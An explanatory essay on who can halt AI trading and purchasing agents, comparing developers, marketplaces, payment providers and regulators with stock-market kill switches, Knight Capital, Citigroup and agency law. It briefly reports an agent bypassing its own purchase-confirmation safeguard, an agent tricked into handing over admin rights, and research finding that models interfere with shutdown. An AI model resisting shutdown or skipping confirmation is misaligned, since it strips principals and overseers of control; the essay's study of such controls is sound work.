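# Who should hold the kill switch in markets of AI agents

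## The parties who can stop a trading agent, and what each stop does

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or payments with little or no human approval of each step. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. Some principals now let agents compare suppliers, place orders, trade assets and pay. If the seller also uses an agent, the two programs can agree a deal and transfer the money before any person has read the terms. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, defines such markets by whether the software can change someone's obligations. A chatbot that explains a risk report doesn't count, however sophisticated it is, but a simple script with access to a wallet may, because it can incur or pay a debt. Ordinary trading algorithms work within a single firm, under that firm's own controls. In the markets Gong describes, an agent might buy data from a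 second agent and pay a third to carry out a transaction, and each may depend on a model, wallet or data feed that another company controls.

These markets are still small. Assistants such as Meta's Muse became able to buy with a cardholder's card only in the autumn of 2026, and payments executives say such purchases are still few, though they expect many more, according to Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), a law firm's briefing on a July discussion, reports that volumes had fallen materially on x402, a protocol through which software pays for web services in digital currency. Participants wondered whether incentives rather than real demand had produced the early numbers.

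### Six possible holders

A halt is any act that prevents an agent, a group of agents or a whole market from continuing to trade. A kill switch is a halt that somebody has prepared in advance, so that a named party can use it at once. Whoever has both the authority and the technical means to order a halt is a holder. Trading agents rarely come with one obvious holder. Denton (2025), in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, points out that modern AI systems run in the cloud, across several platforms and legal regimes, so that there is often no single physical off-switch. Six parties come into question:

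- The principal gives the agent its instructions, its budget and its logins, and usually controls the program itself.
- The model developer trains the model on which the agent runs and, in most cases, serves it over the internet, so that the agent's decisions depend on answers from the developer's servers.
- The marketplace is the venue where agents find each other and agree trades, and it sets the rules of entry.
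- The payment provider (a card network, bank, processor or wallet) moves the money for the agent's purchases.
- The settlement body makes the transfer final. In securities markets this is often a clearinghouse, which stands between buyer and seller after a trade and guarantees that it settles. For an ordinary purchase it is the system through which banks pay each other.
- The regulator has powers under law and mostly works through the others, by ordering them to act.

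In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Perez (2026) also counts the firms that supply servers, processors and electricity among those able to interrupt an AI system. Cutting the power is a crude way to stop a trading agent, because it may destroy the logs that investigators would need and leaves every order the agent has already placed standing. Perez concludes that the developer, the firm using the system and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of it, but none of them can stop all of it. He also concludes that no single actor, public or private, has the authority to do so.

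### A faulty purchasing agent

This section uses an invented example with assumed figures. A manufacturer uses an agent to reorder supplies. The agent runs on a model that the firm rents from a developer, finds sellers on an online marketplace and pays through the firm's payment provider. A fault then makes it place 30 unwanted orders a minute at $200 each. If the firm can neither use nor return the goods, it loses $6,000 a minute, or $360,000 an hour.

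Documented faults of this kind have been smaller. Denton reports that a journalist's agent, OpenAI's Operator, got past its own safeguards and spent $31 on a dozen eggs, including tip and priority fee, without asking its user to confirm. Like each of the invented orders, the egg purchase looks valid to the seller when taken alone.

### What keeps running after each halt

The model drafts an order, the agent's program sends it, the marketplace accepts it, the payment provider approves the charge, and the settlement body makes the payment final. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an IMF note, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) divide this process into three layers: forming an intention, authorization, and settlement. They would keep AI's unpredictable reasoning in the first layer and run the other two on fixed rules, because they think the main danger is letting adaptive systems make irreversible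 payments without proper checks.

A halt near the start of this path prevents new orders but does nothing about in-flight transactions, which are orders or payments the agent has sent but that are not yet final when the halt takes effect. If an order takes five minutes to become final (another assumption), the faulty agent has $30,000 of orders in flight at any moment. A halt near the end of the path can catch some of that $30,000, but the agent keeps sending new orders.

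Most people probably picture a kill switch as ending the agent's program. The principal closes the process or shuts down the server, and vendors have begun to sell tools for this, such as the AI Kill Switch for corporate security teams described in PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The agent then sends nothing more, though Perez notes that someone or something could start the program again elsewhere. The model continues to serve its other customers. Ending the program also does not cancel what the agent has already sent. Gulf News' opinion piece *AI’s kill switch* points out that the business has to find out whether each payment is pending, complete or still open to cancellation.

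The developer can instead cut off the model's output by refusing requests from the firm's account. Perez distinguishes the model, which only emits a request to send an order, from the program, which holds the relevant account and carries out the request. So if the model has already drafted a batch of 500 orders, the program may go on sending them after the cutoff. It may also switch to a second model, if the firm has arranged a backup. The cutoff also stops any other service that the firm runs on the same account with the developer. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to separate an agent's execution, its supporting infrastructure and the model service where they can. That separation ought to make it easier to stop one of them and leave the rest working.

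Revocation is the withdrawal of an agent's credentials (the passwords and digital keys that open an account) or its legal authority to act, whether or not its program is still running. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) treats revocation as a "legal kill switch" that ends the agent's authority. The faulty program would keep trying to act, but other systems would reject its attempts. This requires the revocation to reach every key the agent has passed on to helper agents, and the firm to be able to withdraw the agent's access without locking out its staff. The second condition often fails because an agent that pays a vendor twice does so, as PYMNTS put it, with a real employee or system login. Jim Sherlock, a security executive interviewed in Billy Hurley's IT Brew article *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, favours giving each agent its own identity, with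 credentials that expire automatically. Revocation does not affect orders the agent has already placed.

A marketplace can refuse the agent's orders. In November 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced a version of this for its customers, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026). The customer chooses a percentage loss, and if the portfolio falls below that threshold, the agent stops placing trades until the customer switches trading back on. The principal therefore sets the limit, and the venue enforces it. A refusal at one venue does not stop the program itself, however, and Perez warns that a program which loses access to one tool may retry, substitute another or take a different route. The purchasing agent could carry on at a rival marketplace, and sellers who had already accepted its orders may be packing the goods.

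Payment providers can refuse the charges. Denton thinks that withdrawing access to the main payment systems could amount to a "de facto 'kill switch'", because an agent that cannot pay cannot do much in today's economy. But a refusal binds only the provider that makes it. Mint reported that JPMorgan Chase has been blocking agents that shop with its customers' card details, while Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup cards remain open to them with the customer's consent. An agent with a second card might therefore keep buying with little interruption. A refused payment also leaves the order in place, so if the seller has shipped, either the firm owes the seller or the seller takes a loss. A settlement body can intervene one step later by holding a transfer before it becomes final, and whoever was expecting the money is likewise owed it or loses it.

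The widest halt suspends a whole market. A marketplace can close its own venue, and a regulator with the right powers can order it to. This stops every agent from trading there, including the sound ones. Earlier trades still have to settle, and the agents keep running, so they may queue orders for the reopening or trade elsewhere. Suspending a market to stop one manufacturer's agent would be absurd, but it looks less absurd if a hundred firms rent the same model and the fault is in the model.

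Interrupting an agent at any point will not undo the messages, orders, payments and altered records it has already left in other people's systems. Perez calls these a "blind spot".

### Perez's four questions

Perez thinks the phrase "kill switch" is misleading because it makes stopping sound mechanical and suggests that a single act turns the machine off. He analyzes any stop by asking four questions.

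1. What can technically be interrupted? This covers where the stop acts, how quickly, and what harm it does on the side.
2. Who may interrupt it, under what conditions, and over whose objection?
3. What evidence is enough to trigger the stop?
4. Whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest it?

The first is about the device, and the other three are about rules and institutions. Perez's best illustration of why those three matter is an escalator accident. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and the steps caught his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. A marked stop button was within reach, it worked, and anyone was allowed to press it, but no one did until a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran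 a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person that July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents cannot show that the campaign made the difference, but the first does show that a working button and permission to press it are not enough.

The technical capacity to stop an agent also matters. Perez's own coding of some 1,400 recorded AI incidents found that this capacity was mostly what was missing with agentic systems. He accepts this, and wants the law to require the capacity as well as settle who may use it.

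The payment provider in the purchasing case shows that the four questions can have different answers for the same party. It can refuse a $200 charge instantly, and its contract with the manufacturer may well allow it to. But a run of equal charges is weak evidence of a fault, and the manufacturer can reasonably reply that it knows its own buying needs better than the provider does.

### What each party can see

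The orders are a mistake only because the manufacturer does not want them, and nothing in the orders shows this. The table lists what each party could plausibly observe in the assumed case.

| Party | What it can see | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Its stock, its budget, its instructions and the full log of orders | Possibly nothing, provided that somebody is looking |
| Model developer | A burst of requests from one account, and the orders the model drafts | The firm's stock, and whether the orders went through |
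| Marketplace | 30 orders a minute from one account, with items, prices and past habits | The firm's needs and its instructions to the agent |
| Payment provider | The amount, time and payee of each charge | The instructions, and often the items |
| Settlement body | Sums due between banks or members | Any view of the agent, since $6,000 a minute vanishes into the totals |
| Regulator | Reports and complaints, after the event | Any live view |

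Bankers have already run into the gap in the table's fourth row. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), an account of a banking conference, notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. The bank may not even know that an agent was involved. Executives at several large banks told reporters that spotting AI bots and shutting them off was difficult to impossible, according to Mint. The principal, in the top row, knows the most, but the faulty agent is its own and may be running at three in the morning, when the purchasing office is empty.

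### Missed and wrongful halts

A holder who sees only part of what is happening can make two kinds of error. A missed halt is failing to stop an agent or market that should have been stopped. For example, the marketplace mistakes the burst of orders for a busy day, and the manufacturer keeps losing $6,000 a minute until the next holder acts. A wrongful halt is stopping an agent or market that should have been left running. If a storm is coming and the manufacturer really does want 30 orders a minute, the burst looks the same to the marketplace, but a halt would deprive the firm of supplies and the sellers of sales.

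When holders try hard to avoid either wrongful stops or failures to stop, they tend to make the other error more likely. In another of Perez's cases, Washington's transit authority at first did not publicize its escalator stop buttons, because officials feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. With AI agents, an outsider may also cause a wrongful halt on purpose. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

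## How finance divides the power to stop among trading firms, brokers and exchanges

Computers were making runaway purchases in stock markets long before AI agents began to shop. They send orders within thousandths of a second, and regulators have spent more than fifteen years working out which firms along an order's path must be able to stop it.

### The path of an order

An order to buy shares starts at a trading firm, where a person or an algorithm decides what to buy. Exchanges deal only with their members, so a firm that isn't a member sends its order through a broker that is. The exchange matches the order with an order to sell, and a clearinghouse then handles the completed trade. Large brokers also trade on their own account, in which case the trading firm and the broker are the same company.

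The trading firm can cancel all its open orders, meaning those it has sent but the exchange has not yet matched. After a match the cancellation comes too late and the firm owns the shares. The broker can check each order before passing it on and refuse it if the customer has reached a credit limit, if the price is far from the market, or if the order looks like an accidental repeat. The exchange can use a kill switch, which cancels a member's open orders and blocks new ones. Many exchanges also offer cancel-on-disconnect: if the connection to a member drops, the exchange withdraws that member's orders, because the member can no longer do so. (Circuit breakers, which pause trading for everyone when prices move too far, work on the whole market.)

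A broker can check only the orders that pass through its systems. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the release in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained its market access rule, describes how firms got around this check. Under "sponsored access", a broker let a customer send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier, bypassing the broker's own systems. Traders called this "naked" access when nobody filtered the orders beforehand. The broker might then neither know what was being traded in its name nor be able to stop it. The SEC calculated that a faulty algorithm repeating a 300-share order at $20 a share, 1,000 times a second, would place $720 million of orders in the two minutes it might take someone to notice.

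### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, began to trade without limit. The SEC reconstructed that morning's events in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

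Knight had written new code for the router to replace Power Peg, an old function it had stopped using in 2003. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg, so flagged orders that reached the eighth server started the old function. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was full, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function. The server therefore kept sending orders for customer requests that had already been filled.

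The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, which led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It lost over $460 million on these positions, or roughly $10 million for each minute the fault ran.

Several people at Knight could have stopped it sooner. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop trading. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, had no alarms, lagged when trading volume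 was high and was not connected to the router. Knight knew how to build such a connection, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when losses passed a set amount.

The technology team looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. While trying to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven good servers, and Power Peg started on those as well. The team presumably could have disconnected the router in the first minutes, though this would have interrupted ordinary customers' orders. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

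Knight was its own broker, so no outside broker stood between it and the exchanges. Each order would have looked valid to an exchange, and it came from a member that normally sent a great many. Still, there were signs of trouble outside the firm. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%.

Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend drill, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. It paid $12 million to settle the 2012 case, which the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

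### Citigroup's mistaken basket, 2 May 2022

Ten years later, Citigroup's London broker had many of the controls that Knight lacked, and a mistaken sale still got through. A trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares as a basket, a single instruction covering many stocks. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. At about $7,684 a unit, this made a basket of $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that normally shows the total value. However, the price feed was down and the system substituted a price of minus 1, so the field showed minus 58 million, the figure the trader expected to see.

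Citigroup's order-entry system had hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss. It listed all 711 warnings in one pop-up, with 18 visible unless the trader scrolled down. Only 65 were hard blocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings with one click, then clicked "OK" on a final box that gave the total as about $196 billion.

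| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248bn |
| Refused by the trading system (missing data, closed markets) | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended automatically after trading began | 242 | $163bn |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in all, including parts of orders that it later suspended. It lost $48 million.

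The hard blocks applied to each stock separately, with a ceiling of $2 billion, so they removed the largest pieces of the basket and let the rest through. A hard block on the value of the whole basket would have cancelled everything. Citigroup had used one in New York since 2013 but had never introduced it in London. The $7 billion refused for missing data and closed markets was stopped by luck, because the day was a public holiday in Britain. Another control, which suspended orders in any stock whose price had moved too far since the order arrived, caught eight orders. Citigroup had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in the turbulent markets of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

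Human monitoring also failed. The desk that normally monitored such trades was on leave, and its replacement did not escalate any of the 284 alerts about oversized orders. While prices fell, the replacement desk phoned other desks and read newswires to find out what had moved the market. By the PRA's count, the system used by a separate monitoring team filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team e-mailed about the problem 20 minutes after it was over.

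The trader found the mistake at 9:07, when a risk screen showed a short position of $800 million and growing, and cancelled the order at 9:10:30. By then the order had been trading for just under 14 minutes, and a broad index of European shares had fallen by just over 4%. The damage could easily have been worse, but the algorithm was designed to spread the sale over the rest of the day, which gave the trader time to notice. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. The PRA considered the failures especially serious because it had repeatedly given the firm feedback about its trading controls since 2018.

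A soft block, which a trader can override, works only if the trader reads the warning first. An AI agent that can approve its own confirmation requests in effect has only soft blocks.

### Why US rules give the controls to the broker

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, ending naked access. A broker with access to an exchange must screen orders before they go out, using controls reasonably designed to block orders that would breach a preset credit limit for the customer or capital limit for the broker, or that appear erroneous or duplicated. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. With few exceptions, the broker must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control".

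The SEC defended that phrase on two grounds. The broker answers to the exchange and the regulator for every order that carries its identifier. It also assumes the immediate financial risk of each order, so losses from a large enough customer error could ruin the broker and spread to others. The SEC thought this responsibility too great to let anyone else hold the controls, especially the customer, who "would be policing itself". The broker may buy its risk software from an outside company if that company is independent of the customer.

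SEC staff explained in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that a broker may use an exchange's tools, but only the broker, not a sister company that trades through it, may adjust the limits during the day. Brokers evidently still get this wrong. On its *Market Access Rule* page, FINRA, which supervises US brokers, counts it as a failure when a firm lets an exchange set its financial thresholds without the firm's involvement.

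Some brokers objected that the rule would give the controls to the wrong broker. Orders often pass through two brokers, one that knows the customer and one that is a member of the exchange. The member may see only a pooled account, so the broker that knows the customer is better placed to spot manipulation. The New York Stock Exchange still wanted the member to be answerable, because an exchange needs one party to hold responsible for each order and cannot investigate who stands behind it. The SEC compromised by letting a broker assign specific regulatory checks, such as surveillance for manipulation, by written contract to another registered broker with better access to the customer's information. The broker that assigns the checks remains responsible for them. It must keep the financial limits itself, since the SEC wanted those held by the party that would have to pay, even if another broker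 knows the customer better.

Knight doesn't fit this reasoning well. It had exclusive control of its router and bore the entire loss, yet it lacked controls that the rule had required for about a year. Having money at stake gives a firm a reason to build a stop but doesn't ensure that the firm builds one or uses it in time.

### The EU's split between firms and venues

EU law gives trading firms and trading venues separate duties. Under Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all venues. It must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, since otherwise it could only cancel everything. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that the firm must be able to withdraw all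 its orders, or any subset, by a single decision, but doesn't need one button connected to every system.

Other articles address the problems at Knight and Citigroup. A firm must limit how many times a strategy can execute in succession. At that limit, the system shuts off until a designated employee turns it back on, which might have ended Knight's trouble within seconds. The trader and an independent risk function must both monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds. The firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. If a broker lends a client its market access, the broker's controls must be separate from the client's, and only the broker may change their settings.

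Delegated Regulation 2017/584, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, covers the venues. Article 18 distinguishes between suspending a member and cancelling its orders. A venue must be able to suspend a member's access on its own initiative, or at the request of the member itself, a clearing member (a firm that guarantees trades to the clearinghouse), the financial regulator or, where its rules provide for it, the clearinghouse. The venue may use its kill function to cancel orders in three situations:

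- The member, or a client with sponsored access, asks for it because it is technically unable to delete its own orders.
- The order book contains erroneous duplicated orders.
- The venue or the regulator has suspended the member.

A clearing member worried about losing money can ask the venue to shut a trader out, but under Article 18 it cannot directly request the cancellation of orders. The venue must also require its members to have their own kill functions, and it must publish its policies on suspension and cancellation so that traders can find out beforehand when it may step in. The venue's stop is mainly a backup to the firm's. It doesn't undo completed trades, although the venue must be able to cancel them if its own systems malfunction.

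### Regulation AT and the principles that replaced it

Rule 15c3-5 does not apply to ordinary futures contracts, which are regulated by another US agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), which would have required trading firms, their clearing members and exchanges to set limits on orders before they reached the market and to have a way to cancel them. It would also have required some trading firms to register with the CFTC and to keep their source code available for inspection without a subpoena.

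The argument for three levels was that one party might catch a mistake that another missed, because each had a different view of the trading. Trading firms and brokers replied that they would be paying for the same check several times. The source-code requirement also met fierce opposition. In 2016 the CFTC cut the levels to two, the exchange and either the trading firm or its clearing member. In 2020 it withdrew the proposal and adopted three Electronic Trading Risk Principles, which apply to exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions caused by electronic trading, subject all electronic orders to its own pre-trade controls, and promptly report significant disruptions to the CFTC.

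The CFTC's majority argued that the industry had already built most of the controls and that detailed requirements would soon be out of date. Commissioner Rostin Behnam dissented, objecting that the principles required nothing new of exchanges. His objection has some force, since a regulator has little to enforce if a rule matches current practice, until an exchange falls behind its peers. However, an earlier CFTC rule still requires clearing members to set limits on their customers' orders.

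Relying on exchanges is easier in futures than in shares. A futures contract usually trades on a single exchange, so that exchange sees nearly all the orders for it. An American share trades on many exchanges, and only the broker can add up what one customer is doing across them. The manufacturer's purchasing agent can move to a rival marketplace, so its case is closer to that of shares.

### Which AI market roles resemble a broker

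In these arrangements, the main power to stop trading usually goes to a party that sees the orders and bears losses or penalties if they go wrong. The broker meets both conditions most fully, though the trading firm also sees its own orders and pays for its own mistakes. Exchanges see every order on their own venue but seldom pay for a member's error, and US law partly shields them from lawsuits. That may be why EU law spells out when a venue may cancel a member's orders but lets a firm cancel its own at any time.

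Of the possible holders of the kill switch in AI agent markets, the payment provider is most like the broker. A bank that issues a credit card sets a spending limit, checks each charge before approving it and may lose money if the customer doesn't pay, so the broker's credit threshold carries over almost unchanged. The broker's test for erroneous orders doesn't, because it compares an order with the current market price and the number of shares that normally trade in a day. A bank that sees a $200 charge often can't see which items were bought, and industrial supplies have no public price feed.

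Marketplaces resemble exchanges, and some also act as brokers. A cryptocurrency exchange that holds its customers' money and matches their trades can see what a broker sees and, if it lends to them, bears some of a broker's risk. The loss threshold that Coinbase lets customers choose for their agents is useful, but under the SEC's reasoning it would count as the customer policing itself. The exchange would need to set its own limit that the customer couldn't raise.

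The principal is in the same position as the trading firm but often lacks its staff. EU rules are written for firms where a trader and a separate risk function monitor algorithms whenever they trade. A large manufacturer might manage that for its purchasing agent, but a household cannot, so a rule modelled on Article 12 would give many principals a kill switch without anyone to operate it.

The model developer has no real counterpart in finance. The nearest is the vendor of trading software, and EU law makes the trading firm fully responsible for software it buys. But a vendor typically delivers a program that the firm then runs, whereas a developer supplies the agent's decisions one by one and can cut off thousands of firms at once. Finance rules offer no precedent for a supplier with that power, though the SEC's independence requirement suggests a precaution. If it applied here, a bank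 could not rely on the agent's developer for the tool that checks the agent's purchases.

Agent markets also lack the identifier that the broker's role depends on. Every order on a stock exchange carries the code of a member that has agreed to take responsibility for it, even if a client's client sent it. EU rules let a client pass its access on to others, but the broker must still be able to tell their orders apart. No member has taken responsibility for an agent that buys with an employee's login, or for the helper agents it gives its keys to. This is close to naked access, except that under naked access a broker was still legally responsible for the trades.

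## The principal's power to stop its own agent

A principal can almost always withdraw its agent's authority without asking anyone. Anyone else who might hold the kill switch has to justify interfering in somebody else's business, and knows less than the principal about what the agent was supposed to do. But by the time something goes wrong, the agent has usually been dealing with sellers, banks and helper programs, which may go on treating it as authorized until notice of the withdrawal reaches them.

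### Authority that outlives its withdrawal

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, distinguishes two kinds of authority. Actual authority is what the principal has given the agent, and apparent authority is what the principal has led outsiders to believe the agent has. Revocation ends actual authority, but apparent authority can survive it. Blycha and colleagues explain that a principal who has presented an agent as authorized must still honor its dealings with anyone who acts in good faith and without notice of the revocation. They cite *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879, in which a man's insanity had ended his agent's actual authority. A trader who had no notice of the insanity could still hold him to the agent's dealings, because he had earlier presented the agent as authorized.

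Suppose the manufacturer revokes its faulty purchasing agent's authority at 3:30 in the morning, and at 3:31 a supplier that has filled the agent's orders for two years accepts another. The supplier had not been told of the change, so it has a good argument that the manufacturer must pay. When a human buyer leaves a company, the company can write to its suppliers, and a day's delay rarely matters. But a purchasing agent may have found hundreds of sellers overnight, some unknown to anyone at the firm, so someone must first work out from the logs whom to tell.

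Courts have had few chances to apply these rules to software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own statements. The case concerned information given to a customer, not a purchase, but the manufacturer would probably also fail if it blamed its software for an order.

### When an unwanted payment binds the customer

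Revocation also affects who bears the loss when money has left the account. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a summary of the rules by the US law firm Goodwin, describes the position between a customer and its bank as largely settled. Under three sets of rules, a customer who gives login details to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for the resulting payments unless the customer has told the bank that the third party's access is revoked or the bank has breached its own security procedures.

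| Rule | Payments it covers | Position of a customer whose agent exceeded its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation E | Electronic transfers from consumers' accounts | The law presumes that the transfer was authorized if the consumer gave the agent the credentials |
| Regulation Z | Consumer credit cards | The payment is authorized if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, but the consumer can dispute goods not accepted or not delivered as agreed |
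| Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted | Commercial payment orders and all wire transfers | The payment binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith |

Article 4A is the harshest of the three for the manufacturer. Suppose the fault begins at 3:00, a manager discovers it at 7:00, and the firm pays by bank transfer. By then the agent has spent $1.44 million. The manager immediately disables the agent's login to the firm's purchasing system, but a helper agent with its own access to the bank keeps ordering and paying at the same rate until she phones the bank at 7:40. If the bank followed the agreed procedure, the firm bears both the $1.44 million and the further $240,000, because the bank has no reason to treat the firm's internal decision as a revocation until somebody tells it. Had she phoned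 at 7:00, the firm could argue that the bank should bear whatever it paid out after that, although the bank would probably get a reasonable time to act.

Regulation Z gives consumers more protection. Goodwin notes that the card issuer must credit the consumer after a reasonable investigation, and that in practice the merchant absorbs the loss.

None of this settles disputes between a user and the company that provides the agent. Goodwin thinks courts will have to decide these case by case, based on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In one of its examples, an agent books a connecting flight exactly as specified, but the passenger has only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The power to revoke the agent's authority is little help here because the traveler may not notice the problem until long after the purchase. Goodwin advises providers to make it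 easy for users to narrow or withdraw an agent's authority, and to put the change into effect before the next transaction goes through.

### Withdrawing keys from a chain of agents

In software, an agent's authority consists of credentials, and a busy agent collects many kinds. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organizations to count all of them when estimating how much damage an agent could do. The NCSC's list includes the keys that programs use to call online services, permissions to act on a user's account, server logins and open sessions.

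The manufacturer might give its main agent one key, which the agent uses to obtain temporary passes, called tokens, for one helper that compares prices and another that pays. Whether withdrawing the key also disables the tokens depends on how the receiving service checks them. Some services check with the issuer each time they receive a token, so they refuse it as soon as the issuer cancels it. Others check only that the token is genuine and has not expired, so they accept a cancelled token until it expires, unless they are notified of the cancellation.

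The lifetime of the tokens therefore limits the damage. If they last an hour, the payment helper could spend another $360,000 after the firm has withdrawn the key. If they last five minutes, it could spend at most $30,000. This supports the NCSC's advice to use short-lived credentials where possible. However, short-lived tokens need constant renewal, so if the issuer broke down, every properly working agent would quickly stop as well.

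Some access doesn't come from the original key. The agent may have opened an account with a new supplier or signed up for a subscription that renews every month. The firm has to find these in the records and close them one by one.

Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert told IT Brew that firms should list all their agents, divide them into small groups and give each one an identity, so they can use their cloud provider's existing controls to revoke access. A firm can do this only for agents it knows about. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organizations now contain agents that nobody approved, often without the directors' knowledge.

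### The contractual "legal kill switch"

Blycha and colleagues propose to join the legal and the technical revocation. The principal registers its agent and ties it to a contract, part of which is written as code. A checking program, which they call a legal interlock, tests each action against the contract before the action takes effect. The contract names the triggers in advance, such as a breach, the end of the agreement, an instruction from the accountable principal, or the agent copying itself without registration. When a trigger occurs:

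1. The control system revokes the main agent's authority and instructs its interlock to refuse any further action.
2. Every credential derived from the main agent's authority becomes invalid, so its helpers lose their authority without separate instructions.
3. The system passes the revocation on to the interlocks of the firms the agent deals with, which then refuse it as well.
4. A log records when the legal authority ended and when the activity actually stopped.

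The third step addresses apparent authority. The parties can agree that a revocation sent in this way counts as notice from the moment the system records it. A seller that went ahead after its own check rejected the agent's credential would struggle to claim that it reasonably relied on the agent. The contract can also settle who bears any loss that occurs after a revocation is sent but before it arrives.

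This would improve on a manager phoning suppliers, but only among firms that have joined the scheme. A seller outside it has no interlock to receive the message, and the paper acknowledges that new legislation would have to determine whether a registry entry counts as notice to outsiders. The paper also lists empirical validation among its open questions.

The contract's remedy and notice periods must also run out before the revocation takes effect. A 24-hour period is reasonable when a supplier is late with a delivery, but with the faulty purchasing agent it would cost $8.64 million. The firm would need a separate clause that suspended the agent immediately and left the argument about breach for later.

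The legal scholar Noam Kolt has pointed out that terminating an agent may be costly or impractical, because interrupting its work could cause large economic losses or because the agent may be able to resist. Researchers have found that some models interfere with attempts to shut them down. Kolt also cites the observation that stopping an agent may require action against each of its helpers.

Revocation works well against an agent that resists being stopped, since a seller or bank can reject a revoked credential whatever the agent does. It also works fairly well against the agent's helpers, provided that their credentials derive from the agent's. But it doesn't make an interruption less disruptive. For that, Blycha and colleagues suggest narrowing the agent's scope instead of ending its authority. The manufacturer could limit its agent to ten orders a day, or have a person approve each one,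 and the factory would still get its supplies.

### What the products on sale cut off

Several security companies now sell a way to stop agents inside a customer's own organization. The American company CrowdStrike announced its AI Kill Switch in November 2026. It promised that a security team could terminate an agent where it runs, keep it from restarting and cut off its access to the company network. An authorized administrator triggers the stop, and the system logs every action.

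The same announcement said the product stops agents "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". The gateway is a checkpoint through which a company routes its traffic to AI models, and the endpoint is the laptop or server on which the agent runs. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reported that at launch the feature could block an agent's access to its models, while CrowdStrike was still developing controls for endpoints, cloud systems, identities, applications and browsers. In the summary of its own blog post, CrowdStrike (2026) described the feature as quick control over model access and a foundation for wider containment.

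For the manufacturer, this is close to having the developer refuse its requests, except that the manufacturer controls the cutoff and can limit it to one agent. As after a developer's cutoff, the program could still send any orders already drafted, and its logins would still work. An agent whose model runs on the manufacturer's own machines might never pass through the gateway. In a second announcement, CrowdStrike (2026) used this argument against competitors, warning that tools which only watch the network "go blind" when an agent uses a local model. CrowdStrike's kill switch seems open to much the same objection until the endpoint control arrives.

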